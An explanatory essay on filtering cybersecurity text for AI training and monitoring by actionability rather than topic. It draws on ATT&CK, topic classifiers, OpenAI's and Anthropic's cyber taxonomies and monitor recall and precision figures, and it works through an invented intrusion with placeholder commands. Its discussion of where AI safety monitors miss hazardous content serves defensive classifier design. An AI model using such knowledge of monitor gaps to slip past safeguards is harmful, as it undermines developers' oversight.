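# Labeling cybersecurity text by actionability rather than topic in hazard classifiers

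## What does it mean to label cyber text by actionability, and why not by topic?

A hazard classifier is a model or rule that scores text by how dangerous it would be to train an AI model on it or let a model output it. These AI models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Before training, developers can use a hazard classifier to score the pretraining data, the huge body of mostly public text from which a model first learns, and remove the most dangerous text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After training, developers can use a hazard classifier to score users' prompts and the model's answers, as OpenAI's two-stage monitor does.

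Cybersecurity text is hard for such classifiers to handle because much of it is dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Labelling by topic means flagging text for what it is about, which would include everything on hacking, malware and software flaws. The alternative is to flag text for its actionability, which is how far it enables a given reader to carry out a given attack. A newspaper story about ransomware in a hospital and a manual for running a ransomware attack share a topic, but only the manual has much actionability. No published study seems to have tested an actionability filter on cybersecurity pretraining data, so anyone arguing for or against one has to rely heavily on evidence from other domains.

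Whatever a classifier measures, it usually gives each document a number between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which documents are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. Suppose a collection contains 100 hazardous documents. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 60 documents, 54 of them hazardous, so precision is 90% and recall is 54%. At 0.2, it flags 400 documents, 95 of them hazardous, so recall rises to 95% but precision falls below 24%. The lower threshold catches 41 more hazardous documents but adds 299 false alarms. A false alarm in a pretraining filter removes knowledge the model could have learned, and one in a monitor leaves a customer's legitimate question unanswered.

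### ATT&CK and intrusion reports

The hard cases are texts that describe real attacks to help defenders. The best-known collection is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques drawn from observed intrusions. MITRE, a research nonprofit that the US government funds, maintains it. Defenders use it as a shared vocabulary. SC Media explains that a team can report a technique by its ATT&CK number and other teams will understand it without further context. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for acting, such as getting login credentials, and a technique as the way of doing it, such as copying credentials out of an operating system. A procedure is the specific implementation that an attacker used. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). Version 20,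 which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October 13, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks and cloud services alone. The catalogue was dual-use from the start, because MITRE built it for exercises on its own network in which one team imitated known attackers, another tried to detect them, and both used the catalogue.

A procedure example is an ATT&CK entry on how a named group or malware family used a technique. Strom and colleagues describe such an entry both as a "brief description of how the technique is used" and as a reference to the attacker's "exact way" of performing it. It is hard to be both brief and exact in a sentence or two, and procedure examples would pass an actionability filter only if most of them sacrifice exactness for brevity. Some of the behaviour in the catalogue is harmless in isolation. One procedure that Strom and colleagues discuss is running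 a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Administrators routinely run it to fix connection problems, but ATT&CK includes it because intruders also run it to learn about the network they are in.

An intrusion report is a narrative account of a real attack, written for defenders by a security company, a victim or an agency. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), from the US standards agency NIST, lists threat intelligence reports among the kinds of information that help an organisation identify and respond to threats, alongside security alerts, recommended tool settings and "indicators" (the traces an attack leaves behind). According to the guide, an organisation that uses such information to fix a problem makes it harder for the threat to reach others. Public threat intelligence and incident reporting is also the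 main source for the ATT&CK catalogue, so a filter that deleted intrusion reports and spared ATT&CK would keep the summaries but lose much of the material they are based on.

### One intrusion, four versions

An invented case illustrates the differences. A group called Grey Heron breaks into a shipping company, Harrow Freight, and steals passwords from one of its servers. Words in capitals stand in for technical text that a real document would spell out.

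> Version A is a news sentence: "Hackers broke into Harrow Freight in March, stole staff passwords and kept its booking system offline for three days."

> Version B, an ATT&CK-style procedure sentence: "Grey Heron has used TOOL-NAME to copy stored credentials from the memory of Windows servers."

> Version C is a passage from an intrusion report: "The intruders logged in to the file server with a contractor's account. At 02:14 they ran PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND, and eleven minutes later they entered the booking system with an administrator's password. Security teams should search their logs for this command."

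> Version D, a complete walkthrough: "Check that the server runs SOFTWARE-VERSION and that your account has REQUIRED-PRIVILEGE. Turn off its protection with PROTECTION-DISABLING-COMMAND. Run PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND with the settings in CONFIGURATION-FILE. If you get ERROR-MESSAGE, run ALTERNATIVE-COMMAND instead. Then log in to the next machine with LOGIN-COMMAND."

Instructional content is text that a reader can follow or run, such as complete command sequences, working code or configuration. Version A has none, and Version B only names a tool. Version D is almost entirely instructional. It also includes the prerequisites, the order of the steps and what to do if a step fails, which a single command would not provide.

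Version C is awkward because it is mostly story and advice but includes a command so that defenders can search for it. With document-level filtering, a developer has to keep or remove the whole report. Span-level filtering lets the developer remove, mask or rewrite selected passages or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they could take out only the command.

### Topic, intent and actionability

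People often confuse three separate labels for a text. Topic is what the text is about, intent is whether it promotes harm, and actionability is whether it enables harm. These labels give different results for the Harrow Freight texts.

| Version | Topic | Intent | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, news sentence | Cybersecurity | To inform the public | None |
| B, procedure sentence | Cybersecurity | To help defenders | Very little |
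| C, report passage | Cybersecurity | To help defenders | Some, for a reader who already has access to a server |
| D, walkthrough | Cybersecurity | Unclear without knowing where it appeared | High |

The topic column can't sort these texts because every row has the same entry. Intent does better but fails on Version D, because the identical walkthrough could come from a criminal forum or from a course for penetration testers, the professionals companies hire to attack their systems. The commands work equally well for either audience. Conversely, a post that praises Grey Heron and urges readers to attack other shipping firms promotes harm without enabling any. A classifier built to find hostile language would flag that post and could easily miss the course material.

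Security research is another case in which intent misleads. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a vulnerability can be triggered. A researcher may publish one for the benign purpose of persuading a software maker that a flaw is real, but the code may still give an attacker part of what they need. How much it helps them varies a lot, since such code may not be ready for use in an attack.

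Actionability depends on who is reading. A beginner can't use anything in Version B, but an experienced intruder who already knows the tool may pick up a hint about where it works. Any actionability label therefore needs a reference reader, meaning a person or model with stated skill, tools and time, so that annotators can judge what the text enables that reader to do. Without one, two annotators can disagree about Version C and each be right about the reader they have in mind.

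"Actionable" already has another meaning in cybersecurity. Defenders have long used "actionable intelligence" to mean information they can act on. CERT Polska's *ENISA publishes report on actionable information* (2015) describes it as data that can serve as a basis for decisions that prevent or eliminate threats. The report it announces, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists five properties that make information actionable: relevance, timeliness, accuracy, completeness and ingestibility, which is roughly how easily the recipient's systems can take the data in. Johnson and colleagues use the word the same way when they write that combining several sources can make threat information more actionable.

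The same text can be actionable in one sense and not in the other. A list of the internet addresses from which Grey Heron operated is highly actionable for a defender, who can block them within minutes, but nearly useless to someone who wants to repeat the attack. A developer who asked annotators to flag "actionable" security text without defining the term might get back the best defensive material in the collection. Below, actionability always means usefulness to an attacker.

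### How developers build topic classifiers

Topic classifiers take little work to build, partly because internet users have already done much of the labelling. In *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool*, Pelofske, Liebrock and Urias (2021) wanted to find security discussions in open forums, and they took their labels from where people had posted and which tags they had used. A Reddit post counted as cybersecurity if it came from one of 40 security-themed sections, and as something else if it came from one of the 100 most popular sections. For StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, they used the tags that users had attached to their questions. For scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv, they combined a keyword search with the server's category for cryptography and security. This gave them about 218,000 security documents without anyone having to read them.

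They then trained seven models on each of the three sources, 21 in all, and combined them by majority vote because single models did badly on sources they weren't trained on. One neural network trained on StackExchange wrongly flagged 68% of the non-security posts from Reddit. The combined tool did far better on 698 documents from seven blogs and forums that Pelofske and colleagues labelled by hand. It missed 39 of the 420 security documents and wrongly flagged 17 of the 278 others, for a recall of about 91% and a precision of about 96%.

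That precision would not carry over to the open web, because security documents made up 60% of the hand-labelled sample but are a tiny share of ordinary text. In a large set of news articles, the tool wrongly flagged about one in every 184. If one web page in a thousand concerned security, the same rate would produce roughly six wrong flags for each correct one.

The information the tool discards matters more here than its error rate. Before scoring a text, it removes web addresses, code tags and every word outside a dictionary of 24,538 English words. It then reduces the rest to weighted word counts, which don't record word order. Most of a command line consists of options, file paths and tool names that no English dictionary contains. In the Harrow Freight example, the tool would remove most of the commands from Versions C and D and lose the order of the steps in D. A tool for finding discussions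 doesn't need this information, but judging actionability depends on it.

Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), at the security company Trend Micro, built a topic classifier in *PRIMUS* to find more cybersecurity text for training models, rather than filter it out. Their positive examples were 674,848 samples from trusted sources. About 559,000 of these were vulnerability records, and the rest included MITRE pages, threat reports and security companies' websites. For negative examples, they used ten times as many random pages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. They trained TinyBERT, a small language model, to separate the two groups and then used it to score all of FineWeb.

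To find out what the scores meant, they divided them into bands, drew 50 pages from each and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each page "Cybersecurity" or "Other", with a one-sentence reason. In the prompt's two worked examples, a definition of a software vulnerability is labeled "Cybersecurity" and a passage about fences topped with barbed wire is labeled "Other". Harm is not a criterion, so all four versions of the Harrow Freight story would presumably be labeled "Cybersecurity".

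The Primus classifier selected 1.21 billion tokens of text at a threshold of 0.9 and 15.3 billion at 0.003. Yu and colleagues chose 0.003 because fewer than half of the sampled pages below that score were about security. That is reasonable for someone collecting security text for training, since some general text does little harm and can help a model retain what it already knows. But the 0.003 threshold selected about 20 million pages, and a developer who deleted everything above it would probably lose millions of pages on unrelated subjects.

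### What topic labels save and what they lose

Topic labels are practical. Training labels take almost no effort to obtain. Recall should be high, because a text that teaches an attack is almost certain to be about attacks, so a filter that removes the whole subject also removes the walkthroughs. Applying the labels also takes little expertise, since most readers can tell whether a page is about computer security, but only a specialist can judge whether it would enable a novice to break into a server.

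High recall is less assured for pages that are nearly all code, because a word-counting classifier has very little to count. Pelofske and colleagues discarded documents with too few English words from their hand-labelled test, so their error rates do not cover such pages, which include some of the most usable attack material.

ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, proposed a very broad exclusion by topic in a forum post from around 2023, *On excluding dangerous information from training*. He suggested that developers leave "all CVEs" out of the training data. CVEs are entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number and a short description. He also listed whole classes of vulnerability, the techniques for exploiting them, the protections that operating systems use against those techniques,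 and security tools, including antivirus capabilities. He was less sure about the technical details of real incidents, which he called "more debatable". He expected that a small model could easily detect all this material and that few legitimate users would miss it. He thought some leakage would be tolerable because models at the time learned so little from each example.

Most CVE entries are far from Version D. Yu and colleagues gathered vulnerability records that average about 175 tokens, a short paragraph, and they observe that CVE descriptions often omit basics such as the privileges an attacker would need. ShayBenMoshe worried instead that knowledge of recent flaws enables "one-day" exploitation, in which an attacker uses a published flaw against systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Whether a CVE entry is hazardous depends on the reference reader, because it does little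 for a novice but gives a skilled exploit developer a place to start looking.

A commenter on the post objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code. Users in a hurry would put that code on the internet anyway, and criminals would take over the machines running it. ShayBenMoshe replied that writing safe code requires quite different knowledge from attacking systems. He agreed that developers need to know about common vulnerabilities and how to avoid them, and that this information should probably stay in the data, at least for models that complete code. But he said developers have no use for exploitation techniques or the details of particular recent flaws. The reply is a good one, but in making it he stopped sorting by topic. Classes of vulnerability had been on the list of things to exclude, and he was now dividing that material by what a reader could do with it.

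Besides the problem of insecure code that the commenter raised, a topic filter would remove text that defensive skill seems to depend on. When Yu and colleagues continued training a small Llama model, an open model from Meta, on security text they had collected, its combined score on seven security benchmarks rose by about 16%, though nearly half of the gain came from a single task, estimating how severe a vulnerability is. Still, rating severity is ordinary work for a defender, and the model got better at it by training on the kind of material that the CVE proposal would exclude.

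A topic filter run over the Harrow Freight texts flags all four. If only Version D is hazardous, recall is 100% and precision is 25%; if Version C counts as well, precision is 50%. Raising the threshold, the usual fix for low precision, is unlikely to work here because a topic score measures how closely a page resembles security writing. The Primus classifier's positive examples were vulnerability records, company websites and MITRE pages, so it presumably gives the highest scores to pages like those. A developer who used it as a filter with a threshold of 0.9 might well delete Version B and leave a misspelled forum copy of Version D in the training data.

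## Where do AI companies and online platforms already draw this line?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers on live conversations that allow some cybersecurity help and block the rest, and they have published the categories those classifiers use. GitHub and YouTube have rules for similar material. All four companies allow some hacking material, but none decides purely by actionability. Several of their rules depend on severity, meaning how much damage an attack would do if it succeeded. A text can easily rate high on one measure and low on the other. A vague threat to black out a city describes a severe attack but doesn't help anyone carry it out. A tested script for guessing home router passwords is highly actionable, though the damage would be modest.

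### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a safety report on a coding model that the company released in February. OpenAI treated this model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model could remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. It wasn't sure the model had got there, but it couldn't rule it out after strong results on tests that included CVE-Bench, in which models attack real flaws in web applications. The safeguards it added rest on a taxonomy of cyber behaviour and content. OpenAI names three parts of it as the most important:

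- **Low-risk dual use** covers instructions, code and agentic behaviour (a model acting by itself with software tools) that have a legitimate or educational use but could plausibly support an attack.
- **High-risk dual use** covers complex exploitation techniques, agentic vulnerability research, scanning at high scale, and the use of offensive security frameworks against hardened systems, as long as nobody is stealing data, deploying malware or destroying anything.
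- **Harmful actions** are unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems. The category includes help with executable malware, credential theft and chained exploitation, in which an attacker combines several flaws.

This division is based mostly on severity and authorisation. Content becomes high risk through technical difficulty, scale and the strength of the target, and it becomes a harmful action when someone would be doing damage without permission. Topic plays no part, since every category is about cybersecurity. Instructional content doesn't separate the categories either, because the mildest one explicitly includes instructions and code. A beginner's tutorial on scanning a home network with a free tool could consist entirely of instructions and still count as low risk.

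OpenAI separates description from instruction mainly for the attacks it considers worst. It trained the model to be as helpful as possible on dual-use topics in general, but to refuse or de-escalate "operational guidance" for harmful actions. The model should therefore explain how credential theft works but not give a user the steps to carry it out.

The taxonomy emphasizes severity because OpenAI was worried about sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption, which its threat model separates from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit ordinary crime, but the taxonomy was not mainly designed to catch text like a phishing kit with instructions, even though such text is highly actionable. A developer who used the taxonomy to label documents would inherit its emphasis on severity.

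### The two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses the taxonomy to check conversations as they happen. A fast topical classifier first flags prompts and responses related to cybersecurity. A reasoning monitor, which is a language model, then identifies which part of the taxonomy the flagged content falls into, if any, and this determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI says this monitor is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly released model for applying written safety policies.

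This arrangement uses a topic label for the one thing it does well, discarding most irrelevant text with little compute. OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and responses representative of normal traffic and set the threshold so that recall of cybersecurity content was at least 90%. It did not report precision for this stage, but precision matters less than recall here, because a false alarm usually leads only to a second check, while the reasoning monitor never receives text that the classifier misses. The classifier may miss well under a tenth of hazardous text, because a request for malware is presumably easier to recognise as cybersecurity than a question about router settings.

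OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including conversations that an earlier version had wrongly let through and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor had to separate harmful actions and high-risk dual use from everything else.

| Text the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
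| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

If the test contained 100 hazardous responses, the monitor would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 280 others. For 100 hazardous prompts, it would catch about 78 and wrongly flag about 132 others. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. It also lists low precision as a remaining risk, because false alarms create a backlog for reviewers and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

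These figures are hard to apply even to OpenAI's own traffic. The test left out most of the easy harmless cases, which makes precision look worse than it would be in ordinary use, but hazardous requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use, which would push precision down. The test counted both high-risk dual use and harmful actions as hazardous, so it didn't measure how often the monitor confuses the two. It also used conversations, so its results don't establish how accurate classifiers are on web documents.

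Some of the monitor's errors may come from disagreement among experts, because a classifier can't agree with two specialists who would label the same borderline response differently. OpenAI acknowledges that experts applying the same taxonomy can disagree about edge cases, and that training and calibration reduce this disagreement but don't eliminate it.

### What OpenAI changed later in 2026

OpenAI soon extended the approach beyond coding models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, which build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models released in July, is clearer about what the policy permits. Users may get help with cybersecurity education, debugging, automating a company's security operations and "human-led" searches for vulnerabilities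 in code. The policy prohibits the development and indiscriminate deployment of advanced malware, as well as some high-risk dual-use work, such as long-running vulnerability research by the model itself and chained exploitation of other people's live systems.

The words "human-led" make the model's share of the work a criterion, separate from topic, intent, severity and actionability. Two users could get the same description of the same flaw, one by asking about a suspicious function and the other by leaving the model to search a large codebase overnight. OpenAI treats these cases differently because the model does far more of the work in the second, but the description alone wouldn't show which user had received it.

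In the July card, the monitor's cyber recall was 80.6% overall, 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on the model's outputs. These results cover both stages together, on a set that mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The February figures were for the reasoning monitor alone on a different set, so comparing the two can't show whether the system got better or worse. OpenAI gave no precision figure this time. It reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, and that this can hinder harmless users.

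The same monitor design had an overall recall of 94.8% in biology. The test sets for the two subjects differ, so the gap of 14 percentage points may come partly from the choice of examples. Still, the gap is consistent with the suspicion that hazardous cyber text is unusually hard to distinguish from similar harmless text.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it has the same two-stage monitor, along with a feature introduced for GPT-5.6 that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content while it is still writing. OpenAI could already apply stricter blocking to risky GPT-5.6 accounts, but it also trained Astra itself to follow a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the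 dual-use requests that the standard policy allows. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published a comparable list of categories after it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model. The categories range from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish between them.

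| Category | Some of Anthropic's examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data off a victim's machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate |
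| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering, news, education | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic says it prohibits the activities in this category because they help attackers far more than defenders. This reasoning considers who benefits across all users rather than the intent of the person asking. Anthropic also says it prohibits some techniques, such as evading detection and copying data out of a network, even though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use them, because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

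Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A penetration tester and an attacker may want the same exploit, and since the classifier can't reliably tell them apart, Fable 5 is meant to refuse both.

Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities comes closest to actionability, because it depends on what the help would add. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, but it is much more relaxed about flaws that existing tools can find. The answer to the same request can change once competing models can find the same flaws, so a label based on this rule would need a date.

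**Education** is a benign use on Anthropic's list, along with professional certifications, historical vulnerabilities and widely known practices that people can look up in textbooks or on Wikipedia. Public availability seems to matter a lot for this category. But a course for penetration testers is both education and penetration testing, and it may contain walkthroughs as complete as Version D of the Harrow Freight story. Under Anthropic's list, such a course could reasonably go in either category.

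**Threat intelligence** has no separate entry, but the benign list covers most of what a threat intelligence team does, including threat hunting, log analysis and incident response. The list also includes news and "high-level descriptions of cyber activity". The word "high-level" is a mild test of actionability, since it favours text that leaves out operational detail. Versions A and B pass easily. Version C is less certain to pass, because it includes the command that the intruders ran to copy passwords. If that command is part of Windows, running it would be an example of "living off the land" (attacking a system with tools already installed on it), which Anthropic lists under prohibited use.

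Anthropic treats exploit code as high-risk dual use and blocks its automatic generation because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying the patch that fixes the flaw. Developing, improving or even debugging malware is in the next category up, prohibited use, but reverse engineering it (taking a sample apart to learn how it works) is benign. The categories apply to what a person is doing with the model rather than to the code itself, so work on the same malicious code can be prohibited or benign, depending on whether the user wants to repair it or understand it.

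Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are probably fine. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. *Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic support page updated in October 2026, warns that the classifiers on the company's generally available models may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, even though the list calls such work benign. It invites affected professionals to apply for special access.

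### The same request, different users

Both companies have trusted-access programmes that let vetted users do more. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, logged-in users had the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default, but anyone who often used the high-risk ones had to verify their identity to keep access. By May OpenAI had three levels of access, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what happens when users at different levels make the same request.

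In its example, a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which programmers use to build websites. With default access, the system either flags the chat or has the model decline and offer safer help. The model might write a tool that checks for vulnerable versions, rules for searching logs, or a document that explains the flaw's impact and repair without including the exploit. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and explains how to run it. If the user then asks to try it on a live website, the trusted-access model declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, complies.

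The safer help at the default level is a good working model of an actionability line because it stays on the topic and keeps most of what a defender needs, but omits the part that would carry out the attack. The step up to GPT-5.5-Cyber depends instead on whether the user has permission to attack that website, since the exploit already exists by then. OpenAI says it mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber's successor, released in August.

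In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders. For cyber red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. For finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, it reached 100% with Daybreak Blue. The permission has limits, since even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate evaluation of advanced cyber tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) says the general public gets a model that will review code and patch flaws but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits.

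Anthropic now has three tiers too, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and attest to certain security controls. Individuals can get only Defense access. Anthropic works with the US government to conduct an in-depth review of every new organisation that wants Specialized access. By default, the company keeps data from the programme to monitor for misuse.

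In all these arrangements, vetting is useful in a way that intent wasn't for Version D, because a company can check whether the person asking for such a text works for a security firm. Vetting also gives the company a rough way to choose a reference reader, since it knows something about who will read the answer.

### GitHub and YouTube

Online platforms faced a similar problem before AI companies did, but their rules had to cover published material rather than requests. In March 2021, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed a researcher's proof-of-concept exploit for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that attackers were breaking into worldwide. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub asked for public comment and issued a new policy on exploits and malware that June.

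GitHub's policy explicitly allows dual-use security content, including research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. GitHub says that such material has educational value and benefits the security community, and that it assumes good intentions. It prohibits using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as using a GitHub page to deliver malicious programs or control infected computers. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may restrict even dual-use content to disrupt an attack in progress, usually by requiring visitors to log in to access it.

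GitHub therefore draws the line based on how code is currently being used. A working exploit can stay up despite being highly actionable, but it can become a problem when criminals start downloading it from GitHub during an attack. This approach suits a host that can respond to events. However, developers who train models on public GitHub code can't assume the platform has already removed the dangerous parts.

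YouTube's rule was closer to actionability. By 2019 it prohibited "instructional hacking and phishing", which YouTube explained as showing users how to bypass secure computer systems or steal credentials and personal data. That wording prohibited demonstrating how to repeat a break-in but allowed news reports about one. Teachers also give demonstrations, however, and that July YouTube penalised a channel that teaches security to beginners. Its presenter, Kody Kinzie, complained publicly, and YouTube reversed the decision and called it a mistake.

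YouTube's later wording refers to demonstrations made with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data or cause serious harm, and the platform makes exceptions for educational and documentary material. This protects instructors but makes the rule depend on intent again. A video that teaches the same steps in a friendly classroom tone could stay online, even though it would be just as useful to a thief. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a platform that wants to host security courses, but a developer worried about what a model will learn has less reason to accept it.

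### Why a training filter can't copy these rules

A monitor can use the request, the surrounding conversation and the account's history, while a filter for a training corpus has only the document. If a user pastes in Version C and asks for a rule to detect the intruders' command, the request is ordinary defensive work, but asking to adapt the command for another company's server is seeking help with credential theft. When Version C appears in a corpus, there is no request to consider, so the developer has to judge it by everything later users might get out of a model trained on it.

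Much of what AI companies restrict are things a model does, such as scanning thousands of systems or searching a codebase overnight, which have no equivalent in a document. A document can explain how to do these things or contain a program that does them, but someone would first have to work out how hazardous the explanation or the program is.

Using the deployment categories as document labels could lead a developer back to filtering by topic. Several activities that Anthropic lists as prohibited or high-risk, such as command and control, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement, share their names with ATT&CK tactics. Anthropic wants to stop its models from helping people perform these activities, but a careless annotator who applied the same list to web pages would flag most of ATT&CK and almost every intrusion report. OpenAI avoids this problem in its own evaluations by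 drawing both offensive and defensive scenarios from ATT&CK.

Monitoring requests and filtering a training corpus also allow different responses. A company running a monitor can send a suspicious request to a weaker model, ask the user to verify their identity, or watch the account. GPT-5.6 users whose requests are blocked in ChatGPT can retry them on a less capable model. Someone filtering a corpus can keep, remove or edit a document, and the choice affects every user of the resulting model, including defenders whom the company would have vetted. Changing that choice later requires more training, whereas a company can adjust a monitor's threshold after release.

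This makes the monitor's error rates more troubling in a filter. At the 24.1% precision that OpenAI measured on difficult responses, a filter would delete about three harmless documents for every hazardous one, and those three might well be intrusion reports. A developer could accept that loss if the hazardous documents were dangerous enough, but OpenAI's tolerance of this precision in a monitor doesn't justify it in a filter.

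The two-stage design should transfer well. A small topical classifier could discard most of the web, and a slower reasoning model could then read what remained. Yu and colleagues built such a classifier, which cut a huge collection to about 20 million pages. But the reasoning model would need different instructions from OpenAI's, because it would have to judge what a stated reader could do with the document without knowing who would eventually ask about it or why.

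## How could actionability be defined and scored?

No standard definition of actionability for cybersecurity text seems to exist, so the one below is a proposal. For a reader r, an attack t and a text x:

> actionability = P(r succeeds at t with x) − P(r succeeds at t without x)

Both probabilities assume the same time limit and tools. In an invented example, 100 IT support workers each get a day to copy passwords from a practice server, and 2 succeed. If 42 out of another 100 succeed after reading Version D, the complete walkthrough in the Harrow Freight example, its actionability for support workers is 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40. Professional penetration testers might succeed 95% of the time without the walkthrough and 98% of the time with it, so its actionability for them is only 0.03. A text can therefore score low because the reader can't use it or doesn't need it. The score can even be negative,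 since a walkthrough with a wrong command may waste time in which the reader could have succeeded without it.

### Choosing the reader and the attack

To use the formula, a developer has to specify the reference reader's skill, time, tools and starting access. For example, this reader could be a computer science graduate who has never attacked a system and has two working days, a laptop and an ordinary account on the target's network. The account matters because Versions C and D both begin after the intruder has logged in, so even the walkthrough has little actionability for a reader with no way into the network.

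The internet is the hardest tool to specify. If the reader can search the web freely, a widely copied walkthrough has an actionability close to zero, because anyone who doesn't get this copy will find another. A developer who scored a thousand copies separately would then keep them all. To avoid this, the "without" condition should withhold the text and everything else with the same content. AI assistants raise a similar problem because, as they improve, the reader succeeds more often without the text. A score therefore needs a date, as Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities does.

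One document may help with several attacks, so a developer can list attacks, score the document for each and keep the highest score. The developer accounts for severity separately, when deciding which attacks to include.

For a pretraining filter, the formula is still a simplification, because an attacker would query the trained model rather than read the document. It measures how useful the text would be if the model could reproduce it perfectly, which is a cautious assumption for most documents.

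### Why developers need a proxy

Measuring actionability directly would take an experiment for every document, comparing people who have read it with people who haven't. If about half of them succeed at the attack being tested, a researcher needs roughly 190 people in each group, or about 380 in total, to estimate the difference in success rates to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Testing the roughly 20 million pages that Yu and colleagues' classifier selected, with one attack per page, would require over 7 billion participants.

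AI agents could replace people in these experiments at much lower cost, but someone would still have to build a safe copy of the target system for each attack. Using a model trained on the document would also invalidate the "without" condition. Experiments are more practical for a few dozen documents, and could be used to check whether a cheaper proxy ranks texts correctly.

An annotator can estimate actionability by reading a text and scoring it against a rubric. The rubric proposed here has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3.

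| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the steps | No steps | One step | Several steps in order, with gaps | Every step, including what to do if one fails |
| Code or commands run as written | None included | Need substantial changes | Need small changes | Work unchanged on a suitable system |
| Specificity of target and version | No technical target | A type of system | A named product | A named product and version |
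| Prerequisites | None given | Some listed | All listed | All listed and supplied, or the text explains how to get them |

None of the criteria depends on whether the subject is alarming or the author is hostile. The second is the only one an annotator could check by running something. In practice, most annotators would be guessing whether a text meets it, because a command can look right and still fail.

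### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

A developer also has to combine the four scores into one. Adding them gives partial credit for each criterion, while taking the lowest scores the whole text as harmless if any one element is missing. The two rules give different results for the Harrow Freight texts.

| Version | Steps | Commands | Target | Prerequisites | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
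| A, news sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, procedure sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, report passage | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D, walkthrough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

Version D loses a point because it tells the reader which privileges they need but not how to get them. Version C, the intrusion report, includes a working command but doesn't explain what access it requires. A developer who flags every text with at least 6 of the 12 points would remove both C and D. If the developer instead flags only texts that score at least 1 on every criterion, D would be removed but C would be kept, because its lowest score is 0, the same as the newspaper sentence's.

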